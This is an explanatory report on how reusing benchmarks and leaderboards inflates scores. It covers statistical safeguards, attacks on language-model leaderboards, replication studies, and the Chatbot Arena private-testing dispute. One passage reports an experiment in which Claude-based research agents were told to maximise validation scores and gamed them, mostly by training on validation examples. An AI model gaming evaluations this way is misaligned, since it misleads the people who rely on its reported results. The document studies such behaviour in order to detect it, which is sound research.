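The Ladder could be more disruptive on a leaderboard where the leaders win by small margins, such as SWE-bench Verified. If a new entry and the old leader got different results on 42 of the 500 tasks, the self-adjusting Ladder would require an improvement of about 1.3 points. A single Ladder for the top score would have held back all seven of the 2025 records set by less than 0.9 points, unless the new entry and the old leader got different results on no more than about 20 tasks. This would protect well against luck, but some of the hidden improvements could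 have been real.

Teams can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the required number of questions grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of for each team, so that no one needs to know who owns which account.

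An even stricter version returns no scores during the search. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, told AI research agents only whether each new model had beaten their best so far. Across eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, these agents did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores. For 5,000 validation examples and 50 submissions, the guaranteed margin of error was 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement, which is small enough to be useful. The experiments used a validation set, though, whereas public leaderboards also have to show customers how good the models are.

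### The reusable holdout

A developer who is looking for overfitting needs even less information when the held-out score agrees with the training score. The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues builds on this idea with a method called Thresholdout, or the reusable holdout. The developer can see the training set, but only the organiser can see the held-out set. For each model, the organiser compares the two scores, using a threshold with a little random noise added:

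- If the difference is below the threshold, the organiser returns the training score. The developer learns only that the model has not clearly overfitted.
- If the difference is above the threshold, the organiser returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.

The organiser stops answering once the budget runs out. Models that don't overfit use almost none of the budget, so the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set. But the number of times a developer can overfit grows only with roughly the square of that size.

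In the simulation with random attributes, Dwork and colleagues set the threshold at four points. The method prevented the false 63% result. The reported accuracy could still be about four points off, because the organiser returns the training score whenever the difference is small. In another simulation, 20 of the 10,000 attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

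These simulations used less noise and far less data than the proof requires. To answer 400 queries to within five points with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 64 million held-out examples if ten of the models overfit. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's settings for practical use. The method would also be awkward to use with many language model benchmarks, because it needs a training set with the same kind of questions as the test.

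### When users disagree about which model is best

The Ladder assumes that everyone ranks the models the same way. Suppose model A scores 90% on mathematics and 50% on law, and model B scores 75% on both. A developer submits model C, which scores 50% on mathematics and 90% on law. C's average is 70%, so it doesn't beat B, and an ordinary Ladder would publish nothing. But C beats B by 15 points on law, so a leaderboard that serves a user who cares only about law has to reveal something about C.

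With more criteria, many more models can each be clearly best for some user, and each such model gives the leaderboard a reason to publish new information. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) calculated how much this weakens the protection. They assume that users can weight the criteria however they like, and that the leaderboard must accurately report the best score so far under those weights. If the number of criteria stays fixed, the required number of test questions grows with log *k*. Once there are about log *k* criteria, it grows with √*k*, as fast as if the leaderboard had to answer every adaptive query accurately.

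Hiding the scores and naming only the best model under each weighting doesn't remove the √*k* requirement. Restricting the weights helps much more. If users could rank models by only one criterion at a time, causing the same problem would take about *k* criteria rather than log *k*.

"About log *k*" leaves out a constant that matters in practice. When Allouah and Duchi simulated an attack with 2,000 examples and 4,096 submissions, their construction needed 36 criteria before an attacker could tell from the leaderboard how lucky every random submission had been. The theory therefore doesn't show that a benchmark with five or ten criteria is vulnerable, so they also attacked real benchmark data.

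### Attacks on four language model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi used published question-by-question results from LiveBench, the Open LLM Leaderboard and two versions of HELM, a project that tests many language models in the same way. They chose two good models with different weaknesses and built thousands of "routers", each of which randomly picks one of the two models to answer each question. They could score a router from the published results without running either model again. The attacker submitted the random routers, then combined the promising ones by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack.

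The attacker received one of two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the leaderboard published a score only when a router set a new record for the overall average. With Pareto feedback, it published a router's scores on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

The researchers randomly split the questions into a reused test set and a held-out set, and ran the attack on 250 such splits. They counted a "false winner" when the final router beat or tied every real model on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. The score errors in the table are 90th percentiles, so one trial in ten had a larger error.

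| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Submissions | Score error, Pareto | Score error, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |
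| Average | | | | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95% | 49% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions. On HELM Capabilities with Pareto feedback, its average rank against 68 real models was between fifth and sixth on held-out questions, but close to first on the reused ones. The routers were fairly good because they combined two good models, and the attack added just enough points for them to reach the top.

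The amount of feedback explains much of the difference between the two columns of false winners. On HELM Lite, the leaderboard published task scores for about 13,000 random routers under Pareto feedback. Under scalar feedback, it published almost nothing, because the routers rarely beat the overall record set by the real models. On the other three benchmarks, scalar feedback published scores for only about two random routers per trial, so most of the false winners there probably came from ordinary selection bias.

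These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions. At five submissions a day, 32,768 would take one team about 18 years. But Allouah and Duchi's false-winner rates under Pareto feedback rose quickly and then leveled off, so an attacker might not need the full number. Ordinary developers are trying to build better models and do much less damage than an attacker could. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this weakness affects normal development.

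The scalar feedback in the table also protected less than the Ladder, because it published every new record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell from 56% to 8.4% with scalar feedback. With Pareto feedback, which counted an improvement under any weighting of the criteria, the rate fell only from 93.2% to 66.8%. Larger margins reduced the rates further, but they can hide real progress.

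Allouah and Duchi propose a "Frontier Ladder" for leaderboards with several criteria. It keeps a new model's task scores only if they clearly improve on the earlier ones under at least one weighting, and it adds noise to this comparison and to the scores it publishes. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions, but the constant factor can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. It is an open question whether a simpler method could give useful comparisons with test sets of realistic size.

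## Why have heavily reused benchmarks misled less than theory allows?

Allouah and Duchi's attacks used up to 32,768 submissions. Researchers have probably tested many more models than that on the best-known image benchmarks. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and most of them involved many unreported tests. Anyone can download the test images with their labels and score a model as often as they like. If the worst-case bounds described ordinary research, scores on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would have become meaningless years ago.

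In 2019, two teams that shared several members checked whether this had happened. One collected new test images, and the other studied old Kaggle competitions.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the originals came from, and two graduate students on the team labelled them. Fregonara and colleagues later used these images, known as CIFAR-10.1. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed. They then ran a decade's worth of published models on both sets.

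Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When models were allowed five guesses per image, the drop was equal to about five years of progress.

The models kept nearly the same order on the new tests, even though the drop in their scores looks like the damage the theory predicts. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet. The newer models lost the least. If years of tuning had produced gains that didn't carry over to new data, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most earlier test scores to learn from.

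Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{old}}}_{\text{overfitting}}+\underbrace{\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{new}}}_{\text{harder images}}+\underbrace{\mu_{\text{new}}-A_{\text{new}}}_{\text{luck of the new sample}}$$

Here *A* is a score and μ is the true accuracy on that kind of image. Chance shifts a score by only about a point either way on 10,000 images, so the main possible explanations are overfitting and harder images.

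They also sketch a model of what harder images would do. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount *d*, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = \Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) - d$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve. A single value, *d* = 0.45, fits their published CIFAR-10 scores remarkably well.

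| CIFAR-10 model | Original test | New test | Predicted with *d* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

The weakest and strongest models both lost as much accuracy as the same increase in difficulty would predict, so overfitting can explain little of the drop. If the top model's original score had been one point too high, the formula would predict about 93% on the new images instead of 95.5%. The fit is looser on ImageNet, where *d* rises from 0.31 for AlexNet, a 2012 network, to 0.36 for the best model. Overfitting could account for about one point of the best model's original score, but a wider range of difficulty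 in the new images would also produce this rise in *d*.

Another experiment showed how easily the choice of images can change scores. For each ImageNet candidate, the team recorded the share of workers who said that it showed the right object. The team then compared two correctly labeled versions of the test. On the version whose images matched the original test's shares, the average score was 11.8 points lower than on the original. On the version made from the images with the highest shares, it was 2.1 points higher.

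These shares are hard to match because only about ten workers judged each image. Some doubtful images got high marks by luck, and the new ImageNet set contained too many of them. The same selection bias inflates the score of the best of 20 checkpoints. Correcting for the bias in the new set shrinks the average ImageNet drop from nearly 12 points to about 3.6.

Recht and colleagues could not rule out that overfitting had inflated every model's score equally. AlexNet's result makes this less likely. Arora and Zhang (2021) point out in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that AlexNet's designers had developed it on the 2010 version of ImageNet, so the 2012 images that later researchers reused may not have influenced its design. AlexNet still lost 12.5 points on the new test, slightly more than most of its successors.

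### Kaggle's two leaderboards

Researchers can never fully rule out that new images are harder than the original ones. Kaggle competitions mostly avoid this problem. The organisers mix two sets of test examples, one public and one private, and release them all without answers. Contestants submit predictions for every example without knowing which set it belongs to. The website shows only the public scores until the deadline, then reveals the private scores, which decide the winners. If the split is random, neither set is harder than the other, so only luck or overfitting can make the two scores differ.

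Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They focused on the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In most of these, the average difference was within two points and was about as likely to favour the private score as the public one. The five competitions with larger gaps all had unusual data. One split was not random, one test set came from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private set of about 200 examples or fewer.

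One of the largest competitions, on predicting insurance purchases, had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test examples. On a yes-or-no test with as many submissions and examples, the majority-vote attack from the previous section would raise the accuracy of random guesses from 50% to about 70%. In the real competition, the top tenth of submissions scored about one point higher on the public set than on the private set. In a speech recognition competition of similar popularity, the top submissions scored about one point higher on the private set.

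Averages over all submissions can hide overfitting, because the top-ranked submissions are the most likely to have benefited from luck. Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as each submission's. Improbably large gaps were more common than chance alone would produce, especially in the top tenth, and they were least common among teams' first submissions. Mild overfitting would produce this pattern, but the calculation counts near-copies of one model as separate evidence, and with enough test examples even a trivial gap becomes improbable. There was probably some overfitting, usually worth less than a point.

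They didn't analyse changes in rank, because luck alone can reshuffle a crowded leaderboard. That makes sense for a study of overfitting, but it leaves open how often the public leader was really the best entry.

The large test sets in these competitions explain part of the good result. With 59,657 examples, the standard error of a score is about 0.2 points, so contestants could gain little from chance. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting. Many language model benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and AIME, are far smaller.

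### Models that make the same mistakes

Test size can't be the whole explanation, since the majority-vote attack works even on large tests. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, by Mania, Miller and colleagues, proposes that researchers have also been protected by submitting similar models. The team compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that both models were right or both were wrong on an average of 85% of the images, compared with 62% if they had made their mistakes independently. Models from large automated searches on CIFAR-10 were also very similar to one another.

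At these accuracies, 85% agreement corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.6. Under the earlier formula for shared luck, the expected excess is multiplied by the square root of 0.4, or 0.63, so similarity between the models removes a little over a third of the selection bias.

Mania and colleagues express the benefit of similarity between models as the number of models that can share a test set. If researchers fixed their models in advance, ordinary theory would allow 257,397 models on ImageNet's 50,000 images before the risk of any score being off by more than a percentage point exceeded 5%. Accounting for similarity raises this to about a million. The limit is high even without that adjustment, so the main puzzle is why researchers did so little harm by adapting their models in response to scores. The team also proves a bound for that case, but it assumes that every model researchers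 might submit is close to one in a limited collection, which is much harder to check than the similarity of 66 published models.

Blum and Hardt have suggested that researchers follow something like the Ladder without being told to, because they mostly build on models that beat the previous record. Recht and colleagues found this plausible but had little evidence to choose between it and model similarity. The two explanations could both be true.

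### Tests with many possible answers

The attacks in the previous section mostly relied on yes-or-no questions, where a random guess is right half the time. ImageNet has 1,000 possible answers per image, so a random guess is almost always wrong, and its score reveals very little about which answers are right.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, worked out how much this helps. With *k* submissions, *n* questions and *m* equally likely answers, the largest possible overstatement grows roughly as

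$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{nm}}$$

provided *k* is smaller than about *n*/*m*. On a yes-or-no test it grows as √(*k*/*n*). An attacker who starts with no knowledge therefore needs at least *m* times as many submissions, up to a constant, to do the same damage.

Real attackers would start with a good model, which rules out most of ImageNet's 1,000 possible answers for each image. Feldman and colleagues tried this. Their best attack considered only the two answers the model ranked highest for each image, and it gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. On a yes-or-no test that also had 50,000 questions, the majority vote of random guesses would gain about 10 points.

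This protection is weaker for language model tests such as MMLU, which usually offers four answers. Tests with open-ended answers are harder to attack with random guesses. Honest developers don't submit random guesses, so we can learn little about them from either fact. Arora and Zhang doubt that the theorem explains what happened on ImageNet.

### Methods that fit in a short message

Arora and Zhang's own explanation concerns how much information from the test set could have gone into a model's design. They imagine an expert who knew everything about machine learning when the test set was created, then fell asleep like Rip van Winkle. They ask how long a message the expert would need, on waking, to rebuild a modern model.

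The expert's training run will produce different parameters, but this doesn't matter if the accuracy is about the same. The message can include "train with momentum 0.9" without explanation, because momentum is an old technique. It has to explain batch normalization, because researchers invented that technique after the test set existed and may have adopted it for its higher scores on that test.

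A message of *b* bits can describe at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> different models. The expert knows nothing about the test questions, so these models are effectively fixed in advance, and the ordinary bound applies no matter how many scores the researchers saw. The possible error grows with √(*b*/*n*).

Arora and Zhang wrote such messages for two well-known ImageNet models. ResNet-152 took 426 bits if the expert already knew AlexNet, and 729 bits otherwise. The model's observed error, with five guesses per image, was 4.49%. With 95% confidence, its true error was at most 7.39% based on the shorter message and 8.49% based on the longer one. These bounds rule out severe overfitting, but they are much too loose to settle a ranking, since the other model, DenseNet-264, was only 0.8 points behind.

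### Research agents and 32-token summaries

Nobody can put a human expert to sleep for ten years, but a fresh AI agent remembers nothing of an earlier agent's work. Bertran and colleagues used this to test the explanation directly. As described in the previous section, their agents did just as well when they learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. The same researchers also limited what an agent could pass on:

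1. An agent built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, developed models for one of eight tasks. It saw the validation score of each attempt but not the validation examples.
2. Whenever it set a new record, a second Claude agent summarised its method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words).
3. A third agent received the summary and the training data, but no validation data and none of the first agent's code, and rebuilt the model.

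The tasks ranged from predicting incomes in census data to recognising images and training small language models. The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, for 38 of the 41 records. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Agents given a blank summary did only about as well as the first agent's first model, so the improvements did depend on the information in the summaries. One language modelling method involved about 30 non-standard choices, yet a 16-token summary was enough. Results were much worse at eight tokens, because the summary no longer included the batch size and some other settings.

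The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit. They gave the agents the validation examples and answers, and told them their only goal was to maximise the validation score. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels. The validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data for 38 of 102 records. Summaries of up to 128 tokens could not reproduce any of these 38 results to within 5%. They also failed for 6 of the 64 records without such a gap, which were false positives.

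The agents overfitted mostly by training on the validation examples, which this report calls contamination rather than tuning. The experiment shows that short summaries expose blatant cheating, but it is weaker evidence about the slower overfitting that happens when a developer sees only scores.

The 5% criterion is also generous. A rebuilt model could score 4.7 points below the 94% accuracy that the agents reached on CIFAR-10 and still pass, and most leaderboard winners lead by less than that. The formal guarantee is even looser. With 5,000 validation examples and a typical vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32 tokens guarantee accuracy only to within about 20 points, because the proof treats every string of tokens as equally likely. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose and rely mainly on the experiment.

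Claude has presumably also read many papers about which methods score well on famous benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The validation and held-out examples for these tasks both came from standard evaluation data that the field had reused for years, so a method overfitted to those images would look good on both. The researchers point to the agents' gradual improvement as evidence against memorisation, but they agree that newly collected data would be a better test. Their synthetic gene data, which no paper could have covered, gave the same result as the other tasks.

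### Does the reassurance extend to language models?

The ImageNet models mostly learned from the same training images, and Kaggle contestants all received the same training data. Language model developers choose their own data, so one model may have been trained on much more material resembling the test than another.

Researchers have tried to repeat Recht and colleagues' experiment for language models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), from Scale AI, introduced GSM1k, a set of over 1,000 new problems written to match GSM8K, a popular public benchmark. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while many leading models showed little sign of overfitting. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation caused part of the decline.

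Competitions that set new problems every year allow later comparisons, but these are usually smaller. For example, Hochlehnert and colleagues' comparison of AIME 2024 with AIME 2025 was too small to distinguish overfitting from luck.

A drop on new questions can't by itself show why the score fell. Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 old questions and 74% on 500 new ones. The model may have memorised some of the old questions, or its developers may have kept the checkpoint and prompt that happened to suit those questions. The new questions may also be harder, as Recht and colleagues' images were. Chance may explain part of the drop too, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points.

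Other evidence can help separate these causes. If models that finished training before the old questions appeared also do worse on the new ones, the new questions are probably harder. Searching the training data can reveal copies of the old questions. A developer could also rescore the checkpoints and prompts it rejected. Memorisation should raise nearly every late checkpoint's score on the old questions, whereas selection should mainly raise the chosen candidate's. Outsiders can rarely check this because developers seldom release rejected candidates.

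### When agents do the searching

Automated search speeds up reuse and may weaken the habits that protected earlier benchmarks. Toledo and colleagues (2025) found that their agents won fewer medals on MLE-bench when submissions were chosen by validation score instead of test score, partly because the validation scores were misleading.

In Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, a system repeatedly modifies itself and checks every change against one fixed set of questions. Their method, REUSE, decides which changes to keep:

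1. In each round a language model proposes up to eight changes. It can use separate development data, but all it learns from the fixed test is which earlier changes the method accepted.
2. The method compares each changed system with the current one and looks only at the questions that exactly one of them gets right.
3. If a change doesn't help, it should win at most half of these questions on average. The method accepts a change only if it wins so many that luck is a very unlikely explanation.

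The standard of proof rises as the search goes on. By round *t*, after *p* accepted changes with *K* candidates per round, the number of possible histories is

$$\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$$

Each history could have led the language model to propose different changes. REUSE divides an overall error risk of, say, 5% among all the comparisons possible in any of these histories. With eight candidates, a comparison in the first round gets a risk of about 0.0016. In round 100, after three accepted changes, it gets about 4 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. If the two systems differ on 200 of 2,000 questions, the smallest improvement REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 points in the first round to 6.0 in round 100.

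Sun and colleagues tested this on the task of predicting forest cover types, with a small Qwen model proposing the changes. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and they did 30 runs with each method. They called an accepted change false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out examples. These are the results with 2,000 test questions:

| Rule for accepting changes | Accepted per run | Share false | True improvement | Overstatement on the reused test |
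|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score in each round | 13.0 | 19% | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Population search ("Elite") | 14.3 | 21% | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Same strict threshold in every round | 1.3 | 0% | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.02 | 0.05 |

REUSE prevented the false steps without giving up any real progress. A fixed threshold, equally strict in every round, also prevented them, but the system improved much less. Some of the difference is probably because REUSE is more lenient in the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find. With 10,000 questions the difference was small, at 6.90 points for the fixed threshold compared with 7.19 for REUSE.

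The simplest rule accepted a useless or harmful change about one time in five, yet its final system was as good as REUSE's, and its score was less than half a point too high. Here, too, heavy reuse did much less damage than the theory allows. REUSE would be more valuable to someone who needs to trust every change, for example because each one is expensive or risky to deploy. It is unclear how far the result applies to stronger agents. The search covered only one task and a limited menu of standard methods, so the winning designs presumably had short descriptions. Reuse did far more damage in Hu and Tang's experiments when models had only 16 questions to choose by.

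### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of several of these studies, concludes that a benchmark's ranking of models is more trustworthy than its scores. In an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt notes that popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that ImageNet rankings carry over well to many other datasets. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy scores, however, don't carry over, even between similar datasets.

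This is strong evidence about model *designs*. A researcher can use ImageNet to learn which of two network designs is better without believing either score. Fregonara and colleagues' finding that rankings barely change when every model gets the same test-set tuning supports the same conclusion. But the ImageNot experiment trained every design on the same data, whereas customers choosing a commercial language model are comparing finished products, each trained on different and mostly secret data.

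To correct for unequal preparation, Hardt proposes training every model a little further on the same task-specific data before testing it. This would make the ranking a fairer comparison of the underlying models. But it requires permission to train them, and customers would learn less from the results about the product as sold.

Hardt also describes another weakness of rankings that combine many tasks, which is that adding weaker models can reverse the order of stronger ones. Suppose a leaderboard covers three tasks and ranks models by the total number of rivals they beat across them. A beats B on two tasks and B beats A on the third, so A leads 2 to 1. Then two weaker models join. They lose to both A and B on the first two tasks, but on the third they beat A and lose to B. B now leads 7 to 6, although neither A nor B has changed.

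Even on a single benchmark, the top scores can be too close to rank reliably. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's own tests. A ranking may reliably separate strong models from weak ones and still give almost no evidence that the model in first place, the position companies advertise, is better than those just below it.

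Commercial incentives are a more serious objection because they can make developers' preparation unequal. The essay accepts that benchmarks encourage gaming and give large technology companies a structural advantage. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to create meaningful benchmarks. If spending raises scores, the richest developers can raise theirs more, and the ranking will partly reflect budgets. Some of that spending may improve real ability, but an outsider can't tell how much from the score.

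Recht and colleagues could test the ImageNet models on new images because the developers had published their code. Companies that sell access to language models usually keep their training details secret, and they have much more to gain from ranking first than the ImageNet developers did. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers current AI benchmarks fundamentally broken, though still fixable.

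## Did private testing inflate scores on Chatbot Arena?

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes, so there is no answer key to memorise. But a developer can enter many versions of a model under code names and release only the one users prefer. In the spring of 2025, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 versions this way before launching its Llama 4 models. They argued that the leaderboard's organisers had given a few large companies an unfair advantage. The organisers disputed much of this.

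Private testing probably did inflate some scores, but not by much. A developer who tested 50 equally good versions of a model could expect luck to add about 10 to 15 points to its rating, enough to move it up a few places near the top of the leaderboard. Developers could gain more by using the tests, and the prompts that users typed, to build models that Arena's voters like. Those models do win more votes, though they may not be better at anything else.

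### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals which models wrote the answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the project in 2023. It later became a company called LMArena, which then shortened its name to Arena. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, called the site one of the most influential leaderboards for language models and said that billions of dollars of investment depend on its scores.

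The share of votes a model wins would be a poor basis for a ranking, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a single rating. The difference between two ratings determines how often one model should beat the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Chatbot Arena uses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B 60% of the time and to model C 70% of the time. A's rating is then about 70 points above B's and 147 above C's. B should therefore beat C about 61% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two.

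Small rating gaps make little difference to a user. A model with an 11-point lead over another should win 51.6% of their votes, one with a 50-point lead 57%, and one with a 100-point lead 64%. But ratings at the top of the leaderboard are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. That is a gap of about 56 points, or about three points per place, so an 11-point boost could move a model up about four places.

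These conversions are less accurate for closely related models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predict. They attribute this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. If the factor applies to the rating gap, a new version with a 50-point lead over its predecessor would win about 60% of the votes between them instead of 57%. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard.

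Ratings also contain luck. For evenly matched models, each vote carries a fixed amount of information, and Singh and colleagues show that the standard error of a rating based on *n* votes is about

$$\frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ points}$$

That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place. Meta acknowledged in its announcement that it had entered an "experimental chat version". This version, which was different from the model people could download, gave long, chatty answers with many emojis.

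Within days, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. It publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and noted that style and tone had been important factors in the votes. It also promised to change its policies and added the downloadable version of Maverick to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd.

Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at the company, denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta after years as its chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun didn't run the Llama team, but his account fits what happened on Arena, where Meta entered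 a different model from the one it released.

The fall from second place to 32nd was far too large to come from picking the luckiest of many variants. If Meta had tested 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, the best would have scored about 13 points too high on average. The experimental version seems to have been much better at winning votes than the released one, and it would presumably have kept most of its rating with more votes. The leaderboard misled readers because the "Maverick" in second place was a model they couldn't get. Private testing may have helped Meta find a style that voters liked, but nobody outside the company knows how it used the results.

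### How the critics found the private models

Singh and colleagues gathered data on about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Hardly any of this data is relevant to private testing, because LMArena had removed the private models' battles from the data it released. The evidence for private testing comes mostly from 5,864 battles they collected on the site between January and March 2025. Their program started each battle by asking both models who they were, then voted for a tie, after which the site revealed the models' code names. LMArena discards votes cast after a model reveals its identity, so the program shouldn't have affected the ratings.

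Replies from models with names such as "kronus", "polus" and "frost" described them as Llama, trained by Meta. On the main leaderboard, the team attributed 27 private models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. It found another 16 from Meta on the separate leaderboard for models that work with images, and none from a university on either leaderboard.

A model's answer about its own identity can be wrong. Several of LMArena's experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and 14 private models never gave a usable answer. The sample also covered the weeks before the Llama 4 launch, so Meta's total may be unusually high compared with those of companies that weren't preparing a launch. Still, dozens of answers pointed to Meta, and LMArena did not dispute the count in its published reply.

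The practice may be older. Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI passed it on 20 November, and a new Gemini version retook first place a day later. Singh and colleagues argue that no company could develop two leading models in a week, so Google must have been testing several at once. That seems likely, but Google could also have had two models ready without testing either on Arena.

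Both sides had something at stake. Researchers at Cohere, whose Command and Aya models compete on the leaderboard, led the paper, and they disclosed this. They began investigating after complaining to LMArena in November 2024 that an Aya model was appearing in too few battles. LMArena depended on the cooperation of the companies it ranked, and some of them became customers after it began selling evaluations to developers in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

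### Two copies of one model

Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves in March 2025 to see what it could achieve. They entered two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model that handles images, without telling LMArena that they were identical. One copy was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal selection, which were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

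LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* complained that the paper had left out the confidence intervals, which overlapped. The revised paper of May 2025 includes them, so readers can check how surprising each gap is.

| Models entered | Ratings | Approximate 95% intervals | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1069 and 1052 | ±21 and ±22 | 17 points | 15 points |
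| Different versions of Aya Vision 32B | 1097 and 1059 | ±27 and ±21 | 38 points | 17 points |

LMArena is right that the first gap shows nothing unusual about its ratings. If the errors are independent, two identical models with this many votes would end up at least 17 points apart more than a quarter of the time. But the argument by Singh and colleagues doesn't depend on an unusual gap, because a developer who can hide the lower score also gains from ordinary luck. With two identical copies, each with a standard error of 11 points, that gain is about six points on average.

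The 38-point gap is more than twice its standard error, so chance alone would produce one that large only about 3% of the time. The intervals overlap here as well, which shows why overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ. The winner's lead probably reflects both a real advantage at winning votes and some luck. Singh and colleagues don't report a second round of votes for the winner, so it is unclear how much of the lead would have lasted.

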